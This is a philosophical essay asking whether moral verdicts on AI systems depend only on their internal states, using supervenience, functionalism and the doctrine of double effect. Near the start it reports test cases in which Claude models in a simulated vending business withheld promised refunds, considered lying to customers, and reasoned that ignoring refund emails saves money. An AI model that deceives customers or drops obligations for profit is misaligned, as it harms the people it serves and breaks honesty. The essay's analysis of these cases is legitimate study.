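# Does the Moral Evaluation of an AI System Depend on Its Internal States?

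## The question and the terms it needs

Moral evaluation is the judging of agents and their acts. An act may be permissible or wrong, an agent praiseworthy or blameworthy, a motive good or bad, a character virtuous or vicious. Many philosophers hold that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A narrower and much more disputed claim is that, for some verdicts, the difference must lie in the agent's internal states when it acts. This claim matters for artificial intelligence because the internal states of current AI systems come mostly from training, an automatic process of adjustment, rather than from a designer who specified each one. If only present internal states count towards a verdict, their origin is irrelevant, and the verdict can apply to an AI system in the right states just as it can to a person. If surroundings or history also count, the verdict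 may not apply to the system.

### Two assistants and a refund

A customer asks a company about a refund, and an AI assistant replies that the company sent it yesterday. The assistant has looked up the payment log and holds the entry that correctly marks the refund as unsent, but it gives the false answer because reassuring the customer lets it close the ticket. At another company, a second assistant gives the same false answer to the same question because a fault in the payment system had marked the refund as sent in the log it checked. If the log had been right, this assistant would have told the customer that the money was still to come. Both customers read the same false statement and are left waiting for their refunds. This report calls the first the knowing assistant and the second the mistaken assistant.

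If the two were human clerks, few people would judge them alike, because the knowing clerk lied and the mistaken one made an honest error. Any blame for the error probably belongs to whoever looks after the payment system. It is less clear whether the same contrast holds between two pieces of software. In a harder version of the case, the two assistants are exactly alike inside, including their record and their aim. Could they still differ morally because of where they are or how they came to be that way?

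The example is invented, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a similar case in the system card (the report on testing that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Andon Labs, an outside testing group, had the model run a simulated vending-machine business and told it that its final bank balance was the only measure of success. The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund and did not send it. In its written reasoning, it then considered telling her that the payment had gone through, but rejected this as dishonest. It also considered not answering, and considered paying after all because handling more emails from her would take up time worth more than the refund. It ended by leaning towards skipping the payment and getting on with the business. In this episode, the model rejected the lie that the knowing assistant tells, though Anthropic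 lists lying to customers about refunds among the behaviours that Andon reported. A later model behaved similarly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six simulated runs, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

Reasoning of this kind is text the model produced. It is evidence about the states that led to the model's conduct, but how good that evidence is is a separate question. The invented case is better for sorting out the concepts because the states are given.

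### Supervenience and its base

Philosophers use supervenience to state claims about what depends on what. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another set, B, when any two possible things that are exactly alike in B are also exactly alike in A. The B-properties are called the base.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains the idea with a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. Authorship does not, because it depends on who painted the canvas, and El Greco painted only the original. In the harder version of the refund case, an agent's dishonesty might be like the painting's colours, which any exact copy must share, or it might be like the painting's authorship.

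A supervenience claim covers every possible pair of things, whether or not the pair exists, so a single possible pair that is alike in B but not in A refutes it. The claim is weaker if "cannot" in the definition means only that such a pair would break the laws of nature, and stronger if it means that no such pair is possible under any laws. Technical versions, called weak, strong and global supervenience, differ in what they compare. The relation often runs in one direction only. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example of a computer, where there is no difference in the program without a difference in the circuitry, although different circuitry can run the same program. Supervenience is also transitive: if A supervenes on B, and B supervenes on C, then A supervenes on C. Saying that A supervenes on B means that the two vary together, but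 does not explain why.

In ethics the base is usually very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act were exactly like his, including the amount stolen, the method, his customers' trust in him, what he did with the money, and all the consequences, it seems that the second act could not be right. Most of these facts lie outside the manager's head. Someone can therefore accept the example and still think that two managers with identical thoughts might differ morally, for instance because one ruined his clients and the other, by luck, did not.

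Internal supervenience is the same kind of claim with a much smaller base. On this view, two agents alike in their internal states must be alike in a given kind of moral evaluation. Philosophers hold similar views on other topics. For example, internalists about justified belief hold that two people cannot differ in whether their beliefs are justified unless they differ mentally in some way.

### Internal states and duplicates

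An internal state is a state an agent is in at a time, described without reference to its surroundings or its past. This restriction matters because ordinary words often refer to a thing's surroundings without our noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) contrasts mass, which a thing has purely in virtue of the way it is, with weight, which depends on how it interacts with the world. Its other standard example is Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, although his death did not in itself change anything in her.

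The philosopher David Lewis used duplicates to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic properties. Perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, but will differ in their extrinsic properties if their surroundings differ. An intrinsic duplicate of an agent therefore has all the agent's intrinsic properties, though its surroundings and history may be quite different.

On this test, being mistaken is an extrinsic property, like being a widow and unlike having a certain mass. An intrinsic duplicate of the mistaken assistant could be deployed at a company whose payment system works. The duplicate would hold the same line from the log and send the same reply, but its reply would be true because the money did go out. The two assistants are internally identical, yet only the first has told its customer something false. So if a verdict depends on the falsehood itself, or on the customer's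 loss, it does not supervene on internal states, though a verdict on the assistant's honesty still might.

The knowing assistant could have an exact duplicate with a different history, too. Suppose one became ready to deceive customers through ordinary training, while the other was truthful until a saboteur altered it last night. A person who blames the first and excuses the second thinks that history matters in its own right. Or suppose the duplicates have always operated in different surroundings. According to content externalism, what a mental state is about depends partly on its surroundings, so even the intentions of the two might differ.

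### Physical and functional states

An agent's physical states are its internal states described by their material, such as a pattern of firing neurons or of voltages on a chip. A functional state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, whatever its material. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism (2008) compares memory with a mousetrap. We might call anything that traps or kills mice a mousetrap. Similarly, if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, then anything with that function counts as a memory.

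Functionalism is the doctrine that mental states are functional states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates it with a deliberately simple account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In people, some type of neural activity may play this role. If silicon states played it in a Martian or an android, then on this theory those creatures would be in pain too. One can speak of functional states without accepting functionalism, for example by saying that a thermostat has them while leaving open whether it has mental states.

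The effects of a functional state depend on which other states accompany it. A belief that it will rain leads someone to take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Similarly, an assistant with a record that the refund is unsent will reply "we have not sent it" if it aims to inform the customer, but it may say the opposite if it aims to close the ticket. The knowing and the mistaken assistant produce the same sentence but have different dispositions. If someone corrects the mistaken assistant's record, its answer changes. The knowing assistant's record is already correct, and its answer would change if it had a different aim, or perhaps if telling the truth closed the ticket just as quickly. This is a difference in functional states, and it exists even if nobody ever corrects the mistaken assistant's record.

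A state identified by its causes and effects is internal only if those causes and effects extend no further than the signals that enter and leave the system. "The state that the log entry *unsent* causes" is therefore closer to an internal description than "the state that a missing refund causes", which describes the world as much as the assistant.

The claim that a moral verdict supervenes on a system's internal functional states is stronger than the claim that it supervenes on the system's internal physical states. Given the same laws of nature, systems that are physically identical inside also have the same internal functional states, but systems made of entirely different materials can share functional states too. A verdict that supervenes on functional states therefore also supervenes on physical states, but the reverse does not follow. For example, someone who thinks that intentions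 require living tissue can accept that a perfect physical copy of a person shares all her intentions, yet deny that a machine with the same functional organisation has any. Only the stronger claim is useful for comparing people with AI systems, because no computer is a physical duplicate of a human being.

### What is inside a trained system

The functional states of a hand-written program can be read directly from its code. Early functionalists modeled the mind on a machine whose operation is completely specified by a table of instructions. Each instruction gives the machine's next state and output for a particular current state and input. A simple refund program needs only three such instructions.

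| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund unsent | Customer asks | Refund unsent | "We have not sent it yet." |
| Refund unsent | Bank confirms payment | Refund sent | None |
| Refund sent | Customer asks | Refund sent | "We have sent it." |

A programmer who wanted this program to deceive customers would change the output in the top line, and anyone with access to the table could find the change. The programmer chose and named each state and decided what it should lead to.

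The assistants in the refund example are learned systems of the type called large language models. Such a model is a network that turns text into numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Four terms cover what is needed here:

- **Weights** are the numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly each quantity in the network affects the quantities further on. They normally stay the same while the system is in use.
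- **Activations** are the numbers that the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output. They are different for each new piece of text.
- The **context** is the text that the model has to work with at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the results of any look-ups, and its own earlier words.
- **Training** is the process that produces the weights. The weights begin at more or less random values. An automatic procedure has the network predict the next fragment of some real text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this an enormous number of times. Later rounds adjust the weights further, so that replies which earn a high score become more likely.

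When the knowing assistant answers its customer, the line from the log is in its context. Its activations contain whatever information the network has extracted from that line, and its weights determine how the line affects the reply. The network has no row labelled "refund unsent" because nobody wrote one. The engineers chose the network's layout, the training data and the scoring, and the training procedure determined the rest.

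Like the refund program, a trained network running on a digital computer has a finite number of possible states, and in principle some table describes it completely, though that table would be far too large to write out or read. The network therefore has functional states in the same formal sense as the program. But no author knew what those states were, so people have to find out by experiment. The rows of the table also don't correspond to beliefs or aims. Each row concerns the total state of the machine, whereas a belief is one of many states that an agent has at the same time. For this reason, most functionalists no longer identify mental states with the states in such a table.

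### Kinds of moral evaluation

People who ask whether the knowing assistant did something bad may mean several different things, and the answers need not agree. They may be asking whether the act was permissible, meaning that the agent was free to tell the customer this. They may be asking whether the agent deserves blame, since a person can do wrong and have a good excuse. They may also be asking about the act's moral worth, which is the credit it earns for the agent's reasons for doing it. Imagine a third assistant, which tells its customer the truth solely because the truth closes tickets faster. It does what it ought to do, but most people would give it little or no credit. People can also judge the motive itself, whether or not the agent ever acts on it.

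Virtue and vice concern lasting traits, which two copies of a trained system can share even when they act differently. Suppose, contrary to the original story, that both refund assistants run copies of one model. They have the same weights and the same readiness to say whatever will close a ticket, and only the line from the log differs. The copy whose line reads "unsent" deceives its customer. The other copy reports what its record shows, "sent", although it would have given the same answer whatever the record showed. Only the first copy has lied, but the two seem no different in character.

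For this reason, it makes little sense to ask whether moral evaluation as a whole supervenes on internal states. Moral worth, for example, may supervene on them even if permissibility does not. The refund also raises separate questions, such as whether the company owes the customer compensation, who is legally liable, and whether an AI system can itself be wronged.

### The argument

The case for evaluating AI systems by their internal states can be stated in three premises. This reconstruction combines claims from ethics, the philosophy of mind and the study of neural networks, and isn't meant to represent any particular philosopher's stated position.

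1. Some moral evaluations cannot differ without a difference in the agent's current intentions and attitudes.
2. These intentions and attitudes cannot differ without a difference in the agent's internal functional states.

   *So* those moral evaluations supervene on internal functional states.
3. A trained AI system can be in functional states of the relevant kind.

   *So* it is open to those evaluations on the same footing as any other agent in those states.

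The first conclusion follows from the first two premises by transitivity. Let M be the moral evaluations, P the intentions and attitudes, and F the internal functional states. If two possible agents are exactly alike in F, they are alike in P by premise 2, and therefore alike in M by premise 1. This argument is valid provided that P means the same thing in both premises. Suppose the intentions that matter to blame depend partly on the agent's surroundings, but functional states settle only intentions described without reference to those surroundings. Then the two premises are about different things, and the conclusion does not follow. If the "cannot" in premise 2 holds only given the actual laws of nature, so does the "cannot" in the conclusion, which is still enough to cover any AI system that someone could build.

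Premise 1 is an ethical claim. It contains the word "some", so cases in which consequences change a verdict don't refute it if consequences leave other verdicts unchanged. The word "current" implies that the saboteur's victim and its duplicate must receive the same verdicts of the relevant kind. Anyone who thinks that an intention's origin can by itself reduce blame for acting on it must reject the premise as it applies to blame.

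Premise 2 is about what it takes to have an intention and makes no moral claim. It combines two claims that people can reject separately. The first is that an agent's intentions don't depend on anything outside the agent or in its past, which content externalists dispute. The second is that a state's role determines whether it is an intention, whatever the state is made of, which someone who ties intention to biology will not accept.

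Premise 3 is partly an empirical claim, and the argument needs it for more than an example. Supervenience alone concerns agents that are exactly alike in the base, and no language model is an exact functional duplicate of a human clerk. Supervenience also does not guarantee that nearly alike agents deserve nearly the same verdict, because a small difference in the base can go with a large difference in what supervenes on it. The second conclusion therefore follows only if "of the relevant kind" picks out particular functional states that otherwise very different agents can share and that are enough for the verdict. In the refund case these would include a state that works as a record of the unsent payment, a state that works as the aim of closing the ticket, and a connection by which the two together produce the false reply. Whether a given network has such states has to be settled by examining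 that network. If no present system had them, premises 1 and 2 could still both be true, but the argument would for now apply only to people and any other agents that have them.

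## What moral supervenience says and what does not follow from it

The first premise of the argument resembles moral supervenience, the much broader claim that two acts or agents cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. Very few philosophers reject moral supervenience outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gideon Rosen calling it "the least controversial thesis in metaethics" (the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true), although Rosen disputes the usual version. The first premise does not follow from moral supervenience, and a more exact statement of supervenience helps to show why.

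### Weak, strong and global versions

Let A be the set of moral properties and B the set of base properties. F stands for any property in A, and G for any property in B. □ means "necessarily", that is, in every possible world. A possible world is a complete way everything might have been. The other symbols are ∀ ("for every"), ∃ ("there is some"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then").

- **Weak:** □∀x∀F [Fx → ∃G (Gx ∧ ∀y (Gy → Fy))]. Necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, it has some base property G such that everything with G has F.
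- **Strong:** □∀x∀F [Fx → ∃G (Gx ∧ □∀y (Gy → Fy))]. Necessarily, if anything has a moral property F, it has some base property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F.
- **Global:** ∀w∀w′ (w ≈B w′ → w ≈A w′). Any two possible worlds with the same overall pattern of base properties have the same overall pattern of moral properties.

The strong formula differs from the weak one only by an extra necessity operator (□). Under the weak thesis, what is right could vary between possible worlds, as long as it is uniform within each world. Right acts might be the ones that maximise happiness in one world and the ones that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative in another. The strong thesis rules this out. The difference matters here because thought experiments about duplicates usually compare an actual agent with a merely possible one, and the weak thesis covers only pairs within the same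 world.

The global thesis compares whole worlds, so it does little to constrain moral judgments about individual agents. If two worlds differ by one grain of sand on a distant planet, their base properties differ, and the global thesis alone allows any moral difference between them. Strong supervenience entails both of the other versions, but philosophers disagree about whether global supervenience entails strong supervenience.

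All three claims are about properties. James Klagge describes another version, which he calls ascriptive, that is about judgments. It says that anyone who believes two cases are alike in every base respect, but still judges them morally different, makes a mistake. At least one of the judgments might be false or unjustified, the person might be misusing moral words, or judging this way might itself be a moral fault. Suppose a reviewer condemns one assistant and excuses another while believing that they are the same in every non-moral respect. If the ascriptive thesis is true, we can know that the reviewer has made a mistake without knowing which verdict to give up. Even someone who doubts that moral properties exist can accept this version.

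### From Sidgwick to Hare

Henry Sidgwick used the idea of moral supervenience, before it had that name, as a practical rule against special pleading in *The Methods of Ethics*. If I judge an act right when I do it and wrong when you do it, I must be able to point to some difference between the cases. He thought we have to accept an accidental element in physical facts, but that with right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation".

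In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, G. E. Moore (1922) made the more specific claim that a kind of value is intrinsic if a thing's intrinsic nature alone determines whether the thing has it and how much. The same thing must therefore keep that value in all circumstances, and anything exactly like it must have the same value. Moore contrasts this with a theory on which "better" means "favoured by evolution". On that theory betterness is objective, since evolution favours some types over others whatever anyone thinks, but it is not intrinsic, because a type that does well here might die out under other conditions.

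Moore's claim has a narrow base, like the claim this report examines, but it applies to goodness and beauty. He suggested that right and wrong stand in a fixed relation to something intrinsic, but he did not say that they are intrinsic themselves.

R. M. Hare used the word "supervenience" for the idea in *The Language of Morals* (1952), though he later said people in Oxford were already using the word in the 1940s. Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* presents Hare's example of St Francis. If St Francis is a good man, there could not be another man exactly like him in all non-evaluative respects who is not good. Franzén adds that Hare mistook the phenomenon for weak supervenience when it is strong.

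The mistake is understandable. Hare thought that supervenience holds because of what moral words mean, and if we read both boxes in the strong formula as "because of what the words mean", then every wrong act has some non-moral description from which its wrongness follows by definition. Few philosophers think definitions can settle moral questions like that. A common solution is to read the two boxes differently. The meaning of "wrong" guarantees that every wrong act has *some* base property that makes wrongness unavoidable, but we can't learn which property from the meaning alone. Similarly, gold atoms necessarily have 79 protons, but scientists had to discover the number.

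### The case for moral supervenience

Most of the support for moral supervenience comes from examples like the embezzling bank manager. It seems impossible for a second embezzlement to match his in every other respect and yet be right. The same is true of any other act, from genocide to insulting a neighbour's hat. A single general thesis explains all these cases, so we don't have to treat each as a separate necessary truth. Väyrynen (2016) gives instances about permissibility, goodness and reasons for action, and finds them all immensely plausible.

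Sidgwick's remark gives a second reason. If two acts were alike in every other way but only one was wrong, we couldn't explain why, and that seems intolerable in ethics in a way that it doesn't in physics. This also favours the strong thesis over the weak one. If maximising happiness were right in our world and wrong in another, with nothing to account for the change, the difference would be just as arbitrary as one between two acts in the same world.

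Hare thought the thesis was true by virtue of the meaning of moral words because anyone who denied it would puzzle us. If someone insisted that two acts were exactly alike except that one was right, we might wonder whether she understood the word "right". This is weaker evidence than it looks, since we might suspect confusion only because the thesis seems so obvious. The suspicion is also harder to maintain against a philosopher who gives reasons for denying the thesis.

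### Blackburn's argument

Simon Blackburn used moral supervenience to attack moral realism, the view that moral judgments describe moral facts. Suppose someone breaks a promise to make people happier, and N is a complete natural description of that act. The meaning of "wrong" does not settle whether acts that fit N are wrong, since neither utilitarianism nor any of its rivals is true by definition. So we can conceive of a world in which all such acts are wrong and a world in which none are, but not a world in which only some are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the ban on mixed worlds. If wrongness is a real property, and the meaning of "wrong" does not tie it to N, it is puzzling why one world could not contain both wrong acts that fit N and acts that fit N but are not wrong.

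Blackburn himself explains supervenience by arguing that moral judgments express practical attitudes and serve to guide decisions, which they could not do if we judged identical cases differently. Critics answer that guiding decisions requires consistency only across situations fairly close to our own, whereas supervenience covers every possible world.

Some realists reply that supervenience is not true by meaning, or that the base does not consist of natural properties. Frank Jackson rejects the other premise and argues that we can analyse rightness in non-moral terms. Realists can also reply that our concepts give us only limited insight into moral properties, so we can know that wrongness depends on natural facts without knowing which ones. Or they can say that we chose to have a concept that works this way, though Blackburn would ask why we chose it. The dispute is mainly about why moral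 supervenience holds, so either side can use the thesis when judging an AI system.

### Doubts about the thesis

Other philosophers have doubted that moral supervenience holds, or that it matters much if it does. Jonathan Dancy suggests that two situations could be indistinguishable in natural terms while a thick concept, such as courage or cruelty, which both describes and evaluates, applies to only one of them. But if Doris's act is brave, it is hard to see how another act could match it in every natural respect, including her fear and her reasons, and not be brave. James Griffin accepted that, strictly speaking, the thick supervenes on the natural. He thought a relation limited to the natural properties that explain the verdict would be much more interesting, but doubted that one exists.

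Thick concepts can also make the argument's first premise look better supported than it is. "Dishonest" is a thick word, so if someone counts "a dishonest intention" among the knowing assistant's current intentions, the base already contains the moral verdict and the premise is trivially true. A fair test needs a more neutral description of the intention, such as the aim of getting the customer to believe something that the assistant's own record contradicts.

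Alison Hills questions the thought experiments, arguing that we may find it inconceivable that someone exactly like Hitler could have been a moral paragon only because we are unwilling to imagine it. With a less distasteful example, such as a lie told out of kindness, we can easily imagine the act being permissible, and equally easily imagine it being impermissible. Hattiangadi's *Moral supervenience* (2020) also argues from conceivability. Rival moral theories each seem conceivable, and if what is conceivable is generally possible, each is true in some world otherwise like ours.

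The usual reply is an analogy with plutonium. Someone who has forgotten its atomic number can imagine its atoms having 100 protons, or 110. But she knows that all possible plutonium atoms have the same number, so she does not conclude that some have 100 and others 110. Likewise, if we can imagine a kind lie as permissible and then as impermissible, that may only show that we don't know which it is. This seems a good answer to Hills's example of the lie, though it does not prove that whatever we fail to imagine is impossible.

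Nicholas Sturgeon complains that nobody has said satisfactorily what the base is. If it consists of natural properties, two situations might match in all of them and still differ morally because of something supernatural, such as how the gods treat one another. If it consists of non-moral properties, the thesis conflicts with the view that goodness is pleasantness. Pleasantness would then be a moral property, so two situations could differ morally while matching in every non-moral property. If the base consists of all properties, the thesis is trivial, because a moral difference is itself a difference in properties. Sturgeon accepts that the moral supervenes on the natural, but only because he already believes that moral properties are natural, and he sees no reason for his opponents to agree.

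One answer is that the argument from cases like the bank manager's does not start from any such belief. Sturgeon's complaint is also less of a problem for the argument about AI systems, because each premise of that argument specifies its own supervenience base.

Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen question how strong the "cannot" is. On Rosen's account, basic moral principles are something like laws of nature. They hold in any situation reached by changing only non-moral facts, but they could fail in some very remote possible worlds. Rosen calls this weaker kind of necessity "normative necessity". James Dreier objects that it makes morality a matter of luck. In some possible world, a parent would have exactly the same loving attitudes towards her child but those attitudes would be evil, and it is hard to believe that actual parents are lucky not to live there. Even if Rosen is right, little changes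 for the refund assistants. When we imagine a duplicate of one, we change where it is or how it came about, and these are non-moral facts, so the moral principles stay the same.

### A wide base does not yield a narrow one

Suppose moral supervenience is true. Its base contains everything non-moral that could bear on a moral verdict, including the agent's surroundings and past. For example, Wedgwood (1999), in *The price of non-reductive moral realism*, takes moral properties to supervene on mental, social and biological ones, and social properties involve other people. A true supervenience claim stays true if we add properties to its base, but it can become false if we remove some.

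For example, suppose Clara promised her neighbour a lift to the hospital on Friday. A woman in another town seems to remember making the same promise to her own neighbour, in the same words, but she only dreamt it. By Friday the two women are intrinsic duplicates. Each thinks "I did promise, but I can't be bothered", and stays in bed.

Clara has broken a promise and owes her neighbour an apology. Her duplicate believes that she has broken one, but she has not. Only Clara remembers promising, but this does not make the two women internally different. Remembering a promise, in the ordinary sense, requires that there was one, so like being a widow, it depends on something beyond the person's present internal state. Both women have the apparent memory of promising.

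There are four possible cases of a woman who stays in bed:

| | She promised | She did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| **She seems to remember promising** | Breaks a promise, and thinks so | Breaks no promise, but thinks she does |
| **She has no such memory** | Breaks a promise without realising | Breaks no promise |

Clara and her duplicate share an internal state, s, so they are equally willing to break a promise. Only Clara breaks one, because their surroundings and histories, e₁ and e₂, differ. The verdict on whether a promise was broken is therefore a function V of both the internal state and the surroundings and history, with V(s, e₁) = yes and V(s, e₂) = no. No function of s alone can give both answers, so internal supervenience fails for this verdict. The case is consistent with moral supervenience, because e₁ and e₂ differ.

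The wide thesis does imply that if two agents have the same surroundings and history but deserve different verdicts, they must differ internally. To establish internal supervenience, we would also have to show that changing e while holding s fixed never changes the verdict. That has to be argued separately for each kind of verdict. It looks plausible for the women's willingness to break a promise, but whether Clara is more to blame than her duplicate is more contentious.

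An AI system can easily be in the duplicate's position. Suppose an assistant promises a customer that her refund will arrive by Friday, and an engineer copies the conversation into a second assistant's context for a test. The second assistant has the same record of making a promise, but it has not made one and has no customer.

### What makes an act wrong

Clara's staying in bed was wrong because she had promised to drive her neighbour, but the complete supervenience base for that verdict also includes the colour of her curtains. Dancy calls the relation between an act's wrongness and the particular features that make it wrong *resultance*. He distinguishes it from supervenience, which concerns covariation with the base as a whole. An act's wrongness may result from only a few features, but the supervenience base has to be much larger because it must include anything that could have changed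 the verdict. If the neighbour had released Clara from her promise, staying in bed would not have been wrong. The fact that he did not release her therefore belongs in the base, although the promise is what makes her act wrong.

Covariation does not show which features make an act right or wrong. A law of physics ties the electrical conductivity of metals to their thermal conductivity, so each supervenes on the other, but this doesn't show whether either explains the other. Being wrong even supervenes on *not* being wrong, since two acts that differ in one must differ in the other. Moral supervenience is also compatible with the principle that everyone ought always to do what I want. Karen Bennett reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that there is wide agreement that supervenience does not fully capture the kind of determination philosophers care about.

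Joseph Raz thought this made supervenience nearly useless. According to the abstract of *The Irrelevance of Supervenience* (2025), he argued that if there is a true supervenience thesis, we do not now have access to it. He held a stronger view, quoted by Roberts (2023) in *The Truth in The Truth in Particularism*, that when an evaluative concept applies to one situation but not another, some further difference between them helps to explain why. The colour of Clara's curtains could be the difference that supervenience requires, but it would not help to explain why the concept applies to only one of the situations.

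Supervenience also doesn't establish which of an AI system's internal states a verdict results from. A verdict on the knowing assistant might supervene on its complete functional state, which includes how it formats dates and which languages it handles well. The further claim that the verdict results from the assistant's record of the refund and its aim of closing the ticket needs a moral argument.

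### Agents that duplicate nobody

That further claim is essential when the agents are of different kinds. Strong supervenience guarantees that a blameworthy clerk has some base property G, and that any agent with G must be blameworthy, but it leaves open how specific G is. G might be "told a customer something she knew to be false to save herself work", which another sort of agent could perhaps share. Or it might be the clerk's complete description, which only an exact duplicate would share. That would still satisfy supervenience, but Margaret Little argues that a principle this specific would explain nothing.

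Three people could therefore agree that blame supervenes on internal functional states and that the lying clerk is to blame, and still disagree about the knowing assistant. One thinks that saying something one's own record contradicts, in order to gain by it, is enough for blame. Another also requires a capacity for guilt, and the third requires an understanding of why deception is wrong. They disagree about which similarities matter, but none violates the thesis, because each treats exact functional duplicates alike.

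Overall resemblance also doesn't determine whether two agents should get the same moral evaluation. The two copies of one model discussed earlier differed in a single line of the log, yet only one of them lied. Two clerks may differ in language, upbringing and temperament, but if they tell the same lie for the same reason, those differences probably don't matter.

Exact duplicates of software are easy to make. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and two copies with the same weights, the same context and the same random choices can go through the same functional states. If a kind of verdict supervenes on those states, any such verdict on one copy also applies to the other, but we can't derive the first verdict from supervenience alone.

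Someone who blames the clerk but not the assistant can easily satisfy Sidgwick's rule, because the two differ in many ways. For example, the clerk has a body, a childhood and a salary. Raz's demand is harder to meet, because it requires a difference that helps explain why the clerk is to blame and the assistant is not.

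## Which moral evaluations depend on an agent's intentions

People often explain a moral verdict by pointing to what the agent intended. For example, the knowing assistant, unlike the mistaken one, was trying to make its customer believe something false. The argument's first premise is the stronger claim that some verdicts cannot differ unless the agents' current intentions and attitudes differ.

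The premise is false for a given kind of moral evaluation if two agents with the same intentions and attitudes can deserve different evaluations of that kind. Philosophers have more often discussed pairs of agents who do the same thing in the same circumstances but with different intentions. Such pairs can show that intention affects an evaluation, but not that it is the only thing that does.

### Permissibility

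According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence provided she intends to save her own life and not to kill. Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 has four conditions:

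- The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009), both pilots are fighting a just war, and each bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to kill them. The two make the same movements, with the same immediate effects, and both help to win the war. Supporters of the doctrine hold that, if the harm is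 proportionate to the military gain, only the terror bomber acts wrongly.

Judith Jarvis Thomson objects that this makes moral advice absurd. Suppose one of the pilots asks us beforehand whether he may drop the bombs. It would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would intend, as if he could find the answer by "looking inward". In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon imagines a commander asking the Prime Minister to approve a raid that will destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. The Prime Minister would not ask which of these results the commander was aiming at. Holton's *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect* quotes a similar argument about a doctor who asks a hospital official whether she may legally inject a lethal dose of a painkiller. The answer should depend on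 the patient's condition and wishes, not on what the doctor hopes to bring about.

Thomson and Scanlon need to explain why intention seems to matter so much. Thomson thinks people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the agent is a bad person. A doctor who dislikes her patient might relish giving him the lethal dose he needs for his pain. Her relish is a serious fault, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty.

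Scanlon gives a different explanation. We can use a moral principle beforehand to decide what to do, or afterwards to assess how someone decided, and he thinks intention matters mainly to the assessment. In one of his examples, a patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a drug. The staff may give the drug to five other patients instead, if it would save them all. But they may not withhold it so that he dies and his organs can save five people who need transplants. Scanlon thinks the second plan is wrong because the need for organs does not justify an exception to the duty to treat him, whatever anyone intends. This differs from the natural explanation, which is that the plan is wrong because the staff would intend his death. In a later book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon calls the appeal of double effect "illusory".

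McMahan replies that the doctrine does not require people to examine their own intentions. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually has no settled intention until she has worked out what she may do. The terror bomber, however, already intends to spread terror, and he can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*. Everyone in the debate agrees that spreading terror does not justify killing the children, so McMahan concludes that acting for that reason would be impermissible. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that it makes sense for the strictest moral rules to govern what we intend. We control our intentions, whereas the effects of our acts also depend on outside causes and other people's choices.

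In another of Scanlon's counterexamples, a woman rescues a man she hates, only because his heir is her political opponent and would have more money for his campaign if the man died now. It is surely permissible for her to save him. It doesn't help to say that she should save him for a better reason, because according to Scanlon people can't choose what to see as a reason.

McMahan answers that the doctrine rules out wrongful reasons but does not require admirable ones, and that wanting an opponent to have less money is not wrongful. He also questions the claim about choice. Imagine a man who could easily save a stranger but cares nothing for her and would gain nothing by it. The only reason to save her is that she needs help, and he does not recognize that as a reason. If permissibility applies only to options he can choose, and he can't choose to act on that reason, then it seems he does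 nothing wrong by letting her die, which is very hard to believe. McMahan allows that he may have misunderstood Scanlon's position, but the example does seem to show that being unable to see a reason does not automatically make it permissible to ignore it.

In 2009, McMahan thought that double effect had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. But the first premise fails for ordinary judgments of permissibility whether or not double effect is correct, because even its supporters don't think a good intention is enough to make an act permissible. Suppose two tactical bombers have the same intentions and beliefs, but one has an outdated map, and the building he takes for a weapons depot is now an empty warehouse. His raid kills the children without any military gain that could make their deaths proportionate.

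There is also a sense of "permissible" in which the two bombers are alike. McMahan distinguishes what is permissible in relation to the facts, to the agent's evidence, and to the agent's beliefs. He applies the distinction to Thomson's example of Alfred, who buys what he believes is poison to hasten his dying wife's death, not knowing that it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks Alfred may certainly give it to her. This seems right in relation to the facts, but in relation to his beliefs it would be murder. If an intrinsic duplicate of Alfred had a bottle of real poison, only the verdict in relation to the facts would change. So permissibility in relation to belief could supervene on internal states. In that sense, the mistaken assistant did nothing impermissible by telling its customer that the refund had gone out.

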